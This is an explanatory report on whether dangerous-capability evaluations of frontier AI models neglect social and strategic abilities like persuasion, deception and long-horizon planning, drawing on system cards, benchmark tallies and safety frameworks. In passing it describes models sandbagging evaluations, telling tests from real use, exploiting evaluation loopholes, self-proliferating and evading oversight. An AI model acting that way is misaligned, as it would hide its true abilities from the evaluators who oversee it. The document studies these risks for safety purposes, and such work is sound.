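# Do dangerous capability evaluations give too little weight to social and strategic abilities?

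## What do dangerous capability evaluations test, and what are social and strategic abilities?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as coaching an amateur through producing a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on the strongest models, usually before release. The results influence whether a company releases a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of autonomous behavior.

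Critics think this range gives too much weight to what a model knows and can work out on its own, and too little to how it handles other agents: whether it can bargain, win allies, lie convincingly, notice a lie, and hold to a plan for months while people try to stop it. Early work included most of these abilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test for abilities that could contribute to tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Of the nine abilities it lists, four are social or strategic: deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and long-horizon planning. The other five are cyber-offense, weapons acquisition, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether anyone is testing it) and self-proliferation (its ability to escape, copy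 itself and cover its own costs).

### How an evaluation works

Evaluators begin with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a specified severe harm. They need one to tell dangerous abilities from merely impressive ones. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, an ability becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment leaves the main constraint in place because its user still needs centrifuges.

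A biology case from the test results Anthropic published in September 2026 for its AI model Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the rest of the procedure. In one of the company's threat models, CB-1, an AI model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon and use it with catastrophic effect.

No one can test that directly without committing the crime. Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines as concrete tasks that testers can feasibly run and on which performance correlates with the ability they care about. Anthropic ran three sets of automated tasks for CB-1. In the first, the model designs the whole process for acquiring a pathogen. In the second, it designs DNA fragments meant to evade gene synthesis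 companies' screening of orders. The third is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which require images. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures risk-relevant knowledge, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out, and not the ability to carry out an attack.

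A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers did not try hard to elicit it. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. For the most demanding threat models, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep revising prompts, adding tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning the model (training it further on relevant examples) until more effort stops improving results. Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's tests, reported that a few weeks of such work improved results by roughly another 30%. Because refusals can be mistaken for inability, Anthropic took several of its CB-1 scores from a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, one without the usual safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused.

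Outsiders cannot easily check how hard a company tried to elicit a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind half marks on this point because the company said it intended to elicit capabilities fully but did not show that its efforts would match those of likely attackers. A model might also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be able to do this, but Anthropic has since found somewhat stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.1 than in its earlier models, which makes sandbagging harder to rule out.

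Evaluators then compare the score with a threshold they set in advance. For the virology test, Anthropic set it at 0.221, the average for human experts, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. For the two pathogen-acquisition tasks, the threshold was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The model did poorly on the DNA task, meeting every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, while even the "low concern" level required doing so for all ten.

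Each of these lines applies to a single test. A capability threshold is broader. It is the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires added safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines it as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Test scores are evidence about whether a model has crossed the threshold, but they seldom settle the question. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway.

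Biology offers an unusually direct check on how well a proxy test reflects real-world ability. Researchers there have measured uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with existing tools. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models averaged 0.277 on the virology test, against 0.051 for novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomized trial of its kind, in which access to a model made no significant difference to whether the 153 participants completed multistage laboratory work, as CSIS reports. There is a clear gap between the test and laboratory results, though those models are well over a year old and today's might do better.

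*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that before anyone extends a proxy's results to a dangerous task, the proxy should predict performance on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R² above, for example, 0.25. In other words, it should account for more than a quarter of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction. A game or a staged conversation may well be a loose proxy for real influence, which is a reason to treat social tests with care but hardly a reason to exclude them while keeping the virology exam.

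### Capability, propensity and ordinary benchmarks

Capability is what a model can do when testers push it, and propensity is how often it does it when free to choose. Shevlane and colleagues assign the two to separate kinds of evaluation, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has an example of each. In the capability example, testers had a helpful-only variant plan and run a simulated covert influence operation, and it did better than the older Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. In the propensity example, testers gave Opus 5.5 malicious requests in coding and computer-use settings, without the extra safeguards that the company applies in its products, and it refused less often than any other model they tested.

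Propensity and capability are easy to confuse when testing social abilities. A study that counts how often a model lies to a customer measures propensity, and a model that almost never lies may still lie very well when told to. Even extensive research on dishonest behavior therefore does not by itself fill a gap in capability testing. Influence is also harder to assess because an eloquent message can have no efficacy, meaning that it doesn't change what people believe or do.

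Dangerous capability suites also differ from general capability benchmarks, the standardized tests in subjects such as mathematics and coding that developers use to compare models and track progress. A benchmark score shows how well a model performs a task, while a dangerous capability evaluation is meant to show how much closer that performance brings a particular actor to a particular harm. The same questions can serve both purposes. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, looks like a hard exam in an academic subject. But people choose tests for the two kinds of collection for different reasons, so a shortage of social tests in one does not establish a shortage in the other. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports large gaps in the testing of social cognition, but it is about general benchmarks.

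### Academic, social and strategic abilities

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw on psychology and neuroscience to divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (which keep behavior aimed at a goal). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on these eight.

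Academic skill covers knowledge, formal reasoning, mathematics, coding and science, which testers can examine using questions and tasks with checkable answers. The taxonomy divides these abilities among memory (knowledge of science and code), reasoning (deduction and calculation) and problem solving (algorithms and scientific discovery).

Social ability is the ability to understand and influence other agents. Within social cognition, Burnell and colleagues distinguish social perception (reading faces, tone and posture), theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe, want and intend) and social skills, which include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. Cooperation means working with others toward a common goal, while negotiation means working with them when goals conflict. A negotiator has to judge what the other side will accept, decide what to reveal, and give up what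 matters less to get what matters more. Since a good agreement can leave both sides better off, a score that counts only one side's gains measures only part of the skill.

Deception is misleading others by hiding or disguising one's intentions or actions. Shevlane and colleagues divide it into constructing believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect the listener, and keeping track of what has to stay hidden. Persuasion is influencing what others think or do, by honest means or otherwise. Phuong described tests in which a model talked with human participants, and the testers distinguished between building rapport, manipulating covertly, maintaining a web of lies, and arguing openly for something against the listener's own interest. Only some of these involve deceit, and a model can also deceive without persuading anyone of much, by staying unnoticed. Burnell and colleagues note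 that deception and persuasion could each count as harmful depending on the context. They don't say the same of cooperation or negotiation, though both can also be used for harm, as when companies form a cartel.

Their taxonomy has no entry for coalition building or deception detection. Coalition building is getting several parties with different interests to commit to joint action, and keeping them committed. It draws on cooperation and negotiation but is more than a series of two-sided bargains, because the builder must work out whose support is necessary, what each party will want in return, and how to keep members from taking a rival's offer. The closest entry in the older list by Shevlane and colleagues is political strategy, the social modeling and planning an actor uses to gain and exercise influence among many others. They gave a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs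 or political negotiations as an example of evidence for it. Such a score would show that a model understands politics, but not whether it can practice it.

Deception detection is the ability to recognize when another agent is being misleading, without mistaking honest agents for liars. Theory of mind is the most similar ability, but a model can correctly infer a character's false belief in a story when no one has tried to fool the model. Shevlane and colleagues do not list deception detection either. Most of the abilities they list are offensive. Detecting deception looks defensive, though a model running a fraud could also use it to recognize an investigator posing as a victim.

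Strategic ability is the ability to choose and revise a course of action over a long period while other agents react to it. Burnell and colleagues list planning under executive functions and define it as forming sequences of future actions to reach a goal. Shevlane and colleagues' description of long-horizon planning is more demanding, since the model should also adapt to unexpected obstacles or adversaries and cope in new settings without much trial and error. Adversaries distinguish strategy from other long tasks such as programming, which can take days but involves no opponent, like a rival firm or a police force, that changes its behavior to defeat the plan. "Strategic" is often used more loosely. Anthropic lists "poor strategic judgment" among the reasons why Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, and the phrase there seems to refer more to choosing a direction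 for research than to competing with an opponent.

### When is an ability underweighted?

A count of tests does not by itself show that evaluators neglect an ability. For example, they have no reason to test whether a model's skill at writing sonnets is dangerous. Giving an ability a smaller share of tests is a fault only if the ability matters to a serious harm, other tests do not already predict it, and evaluators can measure it with reasonable effort.

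An ability can be part of a threat scenario without adding much to the risk. A model can write propaganda in bulk, but CSIS observes that political influence also requires an audience and a presence on the platforms, which the model doesn't provide. Shevlane and colleagues note that the user, or people the user hires, can sometimes supply an ability the model lacks. A terrorist group that already has a gifted recruiter gains little from a persuasive model, but a model acting alone against its developer's wishes might have no recruiter. The same ability can therefore be incidental in one threat model and decisive in another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a way to assess how much an ability matters in cyberattacks. The company studied real high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and considered how far foreseeable AI could reduce those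 costs. An analyst could estimate the cost of the social steps in a fraud or a coup in much the same way.

If models that do well at mathematics and coding also reliably negotiate well, a negotiation test adds expense and little information. There is some reason to expect this, since Shevlane and colleagues remark that dangerous capability results will often correlate with a model's overall capabilities. But a correlation is not enough for a safety decision, because capability thresholds are defined by how skilled a model is, rather than by how it ranks against other models. Even if academic scores put ten models in exactly the order of their negotiating skill, we would not know whether the best of them bargains like a novice or like a professional. To replace the missing test, academic scores would have to predict the level of skill, and keep predicting it for new models that developers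 train in new ways.

Evaluators are probably drawn to computer security partly because the tests are relatively cheap. They use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target system, and a program can check the answer. A test of persuasion usually needs people to persuade. Goemans and colleagues call uplift experiments with human participants expensive and methodologically challenging, and Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. A test that would cost too much to justify for petty fraud could still be worth the money when the risk is a catastrophe. If no affordable test gives a trustworthy answer, evaluators are not wrong to put their effort elsewhere, but the danger remains, and developers would have to guard against it in other ways, such as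 restricting access or monitoring use.

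## How is evaluation effort divided between these abilities and academic skill?

Most of the evidence on how evaluators divide their effort comes from studies that sort the questions or tasks in a collection of tests by the ability each one requires, then count them. These studies mostly cover public benchmarks, because companies keep some of their dangerous capability tests private, so they provide only indirect evidence about the private tests. The results also depend heavily on how researchers define each ability, as the largest of these studies shows.

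### A count of 194,955 questions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, meaning severe harms on the scale of the whole Union. An accompanying code of practice lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities for them to consider. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how much of that list the best-known public benchmarks cover. They chose five of the benchmarks reported in the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer set of expert-written questions would cover more.

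That made 194,955 questions. More than half, 115,700, come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 58,492 come from BBQ, which tests for social bias. The rest come from CommonsenseQA (10,962), Big Bench Hard (6,511 varied problems that were once difficult for models), Humanity's Last Exam (2,500) and TruthfulQA (790 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods).

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the questions. Experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation first labeled a sample of 597 by hand, and Gemini's labels matched theirs more closely than those of GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. That is good for such a subjective task, but about a fifth of Gemini's capability labels were ones the experts had not given, so the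 small numbers below are approximate.

| What the question tests | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.62% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.19% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.20% |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategizing | 851 | 3.04% |
| Manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 | 0.93% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
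| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Evade human oversight | 0 | 0% |

One question can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column averages the shares across the six benchmarks so that MMLU's many questions don't dominate the result. Planning, for example, makes up 8.8% of Big Bench Hard, 8.7% of Humanity's Last Exam and less than 1% of each of the other four, which averages to 3.04%. If we pool all the questions instead, planning makes up 0.44%, and manipulation, persuasion and deception together make up 0.33%.

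Hallucination gets more than 160 times as many questions as manipulation, but most of the hallucination questions test ordinary academic knowledge. Gemini labelled 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination, because a model that answers a factual question wrongly has in some sense made something up. Prandi and colleagues themselves object that this confuses ignorance with invention. MMLU also supplies about three quarters of the reliability questions. The study's main finding is that benchmarks concentrate on a few propensities, but a large share of the questions it counted test academic knowledge.

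The 642 questions on manipulation, persuasion and deception are written questions with expected answers. Such questions can test whether a model spots a manipulative argument or works out who is lying, but they give the model nobody to manipulate. Prandi and colleagues also describe planning loosely, as complex multi-step reasoning and strategic thinking, so a long puzzle can qualify without any opponent. If strategy requires other agents who react, few of the 851 questions are likely to test it.

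No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, and none covered models colluding or conflicting with one another. These three items are also on the code's list, and all involve other agents. But there were also no questions on self-replication or AI research, which are mainly technical, so evaluators overlooking social ability does not alone explain the gaps.

### Two ways to misread the count

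Prandi and colleagues grouped the labels under the code's four systemic risks and reported 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, against 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber offense and 0.4% for loss of control. Hallucination and bias make up 94% of the labels behind the 88.2%, and manipulation itself makes up 0.4%, so the figure is weak evidence that social risks get most of the attention. To calculate the figure, they added 104,640 labels for hallucination, 56,249 for bias, 9,502 for processing several kinds of media, 813 for misalignment and 642 for manipulation, then divided by the number of questions. The sum also counts a question twice if it has two of the labels. They say most of the media questions only describe a picture or diagram in words.

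They conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. Perhaps it is, but testing whether a model invents citations or favors one nationality does not show whether it could persuade an official to approve a payment.

Prandi and colleagues found 48 questions on weapons and hacking combined and 642 on manipulation, so their paper does not show that evaluators favor weapons and hacking over social ability. At face value, social ability gets 13 times the attention, but this ratio reflects which benchmarks they examined. Developers test for bioweapons skill with specialized tests, such as the virology exam that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, rather than with MMLU. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, but these are not among the six benchmarks. The paper also left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, on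 the grounds that they have little direct bearing on safety, so the count understates academic skill too.

They know that companies also commission confidential tests from outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They answer that tests outside the public record only confirm the gap between what the law requires and what companies disclose. That is a fair point about accountability, but it doesn't show how much effort companies spend on each ability.

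Their list of the 23 benchmarks that the five companies reported, before they narrowed it down, is a better guide to the general division of effort. Thirteen mainly require academic skill: seven exams in school, science or medical subjects, three coding tests, two mathematics tests and the problems in Big Bench Hard. Four more mainly require everyday common sense, and two require reading. The other four are TruthfulQA, BBQ, the SecureBio tests and SocialQA, which asks about ordinary social situations. Only Meta and Microsoft reported SocialQA, while all five companies reported MMLU. None of the 23 benchmarks requires a model to negotiate, persuade anyone or plan against an opponent.

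### Measures of general intelligence

Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar view of general benchmarks by judgment rather than by counting. In a March 2026 announcement, Burnell and colleagues named the five abilities that existing tests cover worst: social cognition, executive functions, attention, metacognition and learning. In the accompanying paper, they write that problem solving, perception and world knowledge have many useful benchmarks, but they leave executive functions out of their list of gaps. The addition of executive functions in the announcement matters because they include planning, so the five abilities include the taxonomy's closest matches to both social and strategic ability.

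To help fill the gaps, DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes through Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Entrants had from March 17 to April 16 to design tests and try them on leading models. The two best entries for each of the five abilities were to win $10,000 each, and the four best overall $25,000 each.

The statement comes from a well-placed team, but it includes no figures for the size of any gap. It lists attention and metacognition alongside social cognition, so it does not single out social ability. The entry on social cognition need not involve negotiation or deception, because the taxonomy also counts reading faces and following social norms as social cognition.

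*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives social ability very little weight of its own. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten broad abilities worth 10% each. These abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. General knowledge and mathematics each get 10%, while theory of mind gets 2% and planning 1%, both as parts of reasoning. Planning has the same weight as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, which is one of the ten skills that make up the 10% for speed.

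A model can easily pass the sample questions without much social or strategic skill. For theory of mind, it has to say whether a shopper who picks up a can of Pringles is likely to know that the chips inside are moldy. For planning, it has to fit three European cities into a 14-day trip with limited flights. Nobody in either question tries to mislead or obstruct the model. GPT-5, a 2025 model, earned full marks for both abilities but scored only 57% overall.

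Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their other categories already include interpersonal skill. Common sense includes empathy, captioning images requires recognizing emotion in faces, and reasoning includes theory of mind. These categories cover understanding people reasonably well, but not influencing them, because nothing in the battery checks whether the model has changed anyone's mind. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and they designed the battery to measure cognitive ability, not how dangerous a model is.

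Still, the paper lists seven kinds of AI that could matter strategically. The list includes AI that could engineer a pandemic and AI that could carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but not AI that could manipulate a population or win political power.

### Agents at work

Agent benchmarks could test social abilities by including other people, because the model takes a series of actions in an environment such as a web browser and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. Because many tasks were nearly alike, they drew a sample of 10,288 and used a language model to match each one to the fields of work and the skills it involved. In a manual check,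 the model's choices agreed with those of human annotators about 90% of the time.

O\*NET sorts work activities into four groups: taking in information, mental processes, work output and interacting with others. No single group dominates human work. The benchmarks devote a disproportionate share of their tasks to getting information and working with computers. These two narrow activities account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each activity by its importance in each job. The benchmarks barely cover interacting with others.

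Benchmark coverage is just as uneven across fields of work. Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but employ only 7.6% of American workers. Management accounts for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital and an agent could in principle attempt it.

Wang and colleagues class just two of the 43 benchmarks, Sotopia and STSS, as social. Sotopia has 3,860 tasks in which models act out social situations, and STSS has 40. Together they make up 5.4% of all tasks before sampling. In the two benchmarks with planning in their names, TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning, the model has to satisfy constraints but doesn't compete against anyone.

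Wang and colleagues suggest that convenience explains the imbalance, because people who build benchmarks prefer tasks they can state in a few sentences and check automatically. The same preference probably shapes dangerous capability evaluations, since hacking tests are much easier to score than persuasion trials. If this explanation is right, the shortage of social tests is weak evidence of how much anyone thinks social ability matters.

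Wang and colleagues measure the benchmarks against employment, though, and an ability can be common at work without being dangerous. Much of O\*NET's category for interacting with others is staffing, supervising and advising. Some of the tilt toward software may also be sensible because, as they observe, people use software to do many other kinds of work. The tasks also touch 85.4% of the skills in their classification at least once. But in the agent runs they collected, agents struggled more with coordinating with others, the skill these benchmarks test least, than with self-contained work, especially on simpler tasks.

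### A tally of tests for systemic risk

General benchmarks are only indirect evidence of how people test for danger. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) gathered 19 public safety benchmarks and ran 1,188 items from them on 18 models. They grouped the tests under the same four systemic risks that Prandi and colleagues used, and their dashboard shows the tests in 20 rows. The tally below counts each row once, under the risk they assigned it to. The last column sorts the rows by what makes a model do badly.

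| Systemic risk | Tests | What makes a model do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3 | Helping with weapons (2); knowing hazardous facts (1) |
| Cyber offense | 5 | Agreeing to or helping with attacks (3); obeying hidden instructions (1); refusing honest requests (1) |
| Loss of control | 1 | Saying that it wants power, resources or survival |
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | Political attitudes (6); accepting harmful requests (2); going along with falsehoods (2); manipulating users in ordinary chat (1) |

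Manipulation has by far the most tests, but none of the 11 measures whether a model can persuade anyone. Six examine the model's political attitudes, such as whether it rates democratic leaders above autocratic ones, or how far it agrees with statements from a mid-century questionnaire on authoritarian personality. PersuSafety gives the model the role of a persuader with an unethical goal, and the model fails if it accepts the role, even if it would persuade badly. DarkBench tests whether the model flatters users, pushes its developer's products or steers people into staying longer. All 11 tests measure propensity, so none of them counts under the rule that a dangerous capability evaluation tests what a model can do.

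The same rule excludes most of the other tests. WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on weapons knowledge, is the only plain test of capability in the collection, and Emmerson and colleagues leave it out of their grades. But some of the weapons and hacking tests at least judge the quality of the help. SOSBench checks whether the answer leaves someone more capable than general knowledge would, and CySecBench gives its worst mark to a complete answer with working code. No manipulation test assesses whether the argument would work on the person it is aimed at.

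Emmerson and colleagues do let users of the dashboard bring capability in afterward. They combine a model's safety score *s* with a measure of its general capability *c*, both out of 100:

score(*w*) = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The user sets a weight *w* between 0, which counts only a model's behavior, and 1, which counts only its lack of capability. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 when *w* is 0, about 57 when *w* is 0.5, and 40 when *w* is 1. Each model has a single capability score, *c*, taken from an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, and the formula uses it for weapons design, hacking and manipulation alike. The formula therefore assumes that a model's power to manipulate rises with its general ability, which none of the 11 tests can confirm.

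The manipulation tests were also the hardest to reword. Emmerson and colleagues rewrote their items so that models could not rely on having seen them in training, then asked a person to judge whether each new version still tested the same harm. The person judged that it did in 67% of the manipulation cases, compared with 79% for weapons, 92% for cyber offense and 96% for loss of control. These figures are rough because each category had only 24 pairs, but they suggest that researchers can easily collect many manipulation tests without being sure what they measure.

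### What a count hides

Counting questions instead of tests can reverse a comparison of evaluation effort. Anthropic's virology test has 279 questions, while its simulated influence operation counts as a single item either way. Counting questions would therefore give the virology test 279 times the weight of the influence operation, while counting tests would weight them equally. Neither count measures how much work each test took.

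These counts don't measure spending. A company could spend more on one persuasion trial with human participants than on a thousand exam questions, so social ability could have a tiny share of the questions and a much larger share of the budget.

Evaluations vary just as much in depth. Prandi and colleagues consider TruthfulQA's few hundred questions a more rigorous test of hallucination than MMLU's tens of thousands. For the dashboard, Emmerson and colleagues put every item to the models in several forms, some set in a realistic workplace scenario. When they counted only the worst response to each item, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points, which shows how much a single attempt at each question can miss.

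Unpublished tests are harder to account for. Companies' own suites include more social testing than the public benchmarks do. Google DeepMind, for example, had models try to manipulate human participants as early as 2024. But a good biology test can itself spread dangerous knowledge, so its makers have a reason to keep it private, which is seldom true of a negotiation game. Public counts therefore probably miss more weapons testing than social testing, and the real division may lean further toward technical skill than they suggest.

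Counting tests also means assuming that they all work. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The report devotes about seven pages each to influence and manipulation, to cyberattacks, and to biological and chemical risks. Experts seem to take the first risk as seriously as the other two, although public tests for the ability behind it remain few and indirect.

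## Why do safety frameworks track some abilities and not others?

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous abilities it will measure and what it will do when a model reaches a certain level. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation nonprofit METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Companies also test for abilities outside their frameworks, but a worrying result on those tests usually doesn't commit them to a specific response.

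### What happened to the early lists

When Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous abilities in May 2023, evaluators had begun testing only some of them. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation. OpenAI and its outside testers had examined GPT-4's ability to hack and to buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was working on a test of manipulation, a game called Make-me-say in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Shevlane and colleagues describe no test of political strategy or long-horizon planning.

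Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), cites their list and describes tests of hacking, self-proliferation, situational awareness, and persuasion and deception in one-to-one conversations with human participants. In the hacking tests, the models solved entry-level challenges but struggled when they had to explore and plan further ahead. In 2024, Phuong's team at Google DeepMind tested much the same abilities: persuasion, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning, which is a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings.

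Hacking, weapons and AI development became standard subjects of testing. Self-proliferation and situational awareness remain in narrower forms, and the frameworks have included persuasion at some times and not others. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have never set a threshold for political strategy, even though forecasting scores would be a fairly easy proxy to measure.

A company could test for an ability and still leave it out of its safety framework. Google DeepMind (2024) set thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research in the first version of its framework, published in May 2024. It left out persuasion, even though it was already running persuasion tests with human participants, and did not mention it among possible additions such as misaligned AI and chemical weapons. The company explained only that, based on its initial research, the four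 chosen areas seemed the most likely sources of risk.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI initially tracked persuasion as one of four categories in a December 2023 trial version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The persuasion category also included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

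OpenAI defined four levels of persuasion by what kind of human persuasion a model could match at almost no cost. A low-level model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A medium-level model matches an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a typical stranger. A high-level model matches a "country-wide change agent", and a critical-level model can persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would not release a model whose risk remained above medium after safeguards, so a high persuasion rating could in principle have stopped a launch.

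The company admitted that its levels were speculative, and they would also have been hard to test. Researchers can compare a model's essay with an op-ed, but they would struggle to recruit a comparison group of people who have each changed public opinion across a country.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the list. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which Meta's framework partly inspired. OpenAI has not published how it scored each ability, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from the wording of the criteria.

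| Criterion | Persuasion | Negotiation | Long-horizon strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible: someone can identify a causal path to severe harm | Probably meets it | Doubtful on its own | Meets it |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not yet |
| Severe: the path could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Doubtful | Doubtful on its own | Meets it when combined with hacking or weapons skill |
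| Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost, or with those resources, using the tools of 2021 | Probably meets it | Doubtful | Meets it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or cannot feasibly prevent it once it is under way | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Depends on the harm |

Persuasion meets the novelty criterion reasonably well. Propaganda is old, but the criterion also covers doing an old thing at a new scale or cost, and a government in 2021 could not have held a separate, tailored conversation with every voter. The severity criterion is harder to meet. Shevlane and colleagues counted serious disruption of the social and political order as an extreme harm, such as the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Under that definition, a stolen election is not a severe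 harm unless it leads to something like a war or an economic collapse, so the causal path from persuasion to severe harm is longer and harder to prove.

Negotiation fails to qualify for tracking at an earlier step. A model's bargaining skill might help a terrorist group buy materials, but the deaths would come from the materials, so OpenAI would treat the case as a weapons risk. Skilled human negotiators were also available for hire in 2021. A bargaining game is fairly easy to score, but it is much harder to show that the score tracks anyone's ability to cause mass casualties.

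Long-horizon strategy comes closer to being tracked because it makes other dangerous abilities more useful. OpenAI put "Long-range Autonomy" into a new group of research categories, which it studies but does not yet track. A model has this ability if it can carry out a high-level threat, such as a cyberattack, through a long sequence of actions without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". OpenAI says the threat models in this area are not mature enough for tracking, so measurement is the main obstacle to tracking strategy. Social engineering counts only as a step in another attack, so a model that was very good at deceiving people but could not hack or make weapons would not qualify.

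OpenAI did not even make persuasion a research category, the status it gives to abilities that fail the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It gave nuclear and radiological weapons that status, although it believes that no one can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Difficulty of measurement therefore cannot explain why OpenAI left persuasion out altogether, and neither can the slowness of its harms, because an ability can fail those criteria and still be a research category. Either OpenAI thought persuasion had too little potential for severe harm as it defines it, or it preferred to deal with the risk elsewhere.

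OpenAI gave two reasons for not tracking persuasion in its safety framework: the risks do not fit its criteria, and many of them need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where content came from. Such records help against forged photographs and videos but would do little to protect someone who knows they are talking to an AI and is persuaded anyway.

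### The case for and against dropping persuasion

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts the purpose of that rule, since a harm that people can correct after it starts is less urgent. But people whom a model has persuaded may not want to correct the effects. He thinks this problem begins well below OpenAI's old critical level for persuasion.

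Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for future models, which are the ones a preparedness policy exists for. OpenAI could have dropped its medium level as too mundane and kept the high and critical ones, as it did for hacking. But Mowshowitz probably puts too much weight on speed and reversibility. OpenAI's explanation relies on its definition of severe harm, which even a permanent change in a country's politics might not meet.

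Mowshowitz also objects to OpenAI's method of tracking only dangers for which it can name a path to harm. He thinks a defense is doomed if it covers only the moves one can lay out in detail. The 2023 framework included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", which he says the new one lacks. This matters more for social and strategic ability than for weapons, because the steps to a bioweapon are fairly well understood, while a model skilled at politics could use that skill in ways nobody has written down.

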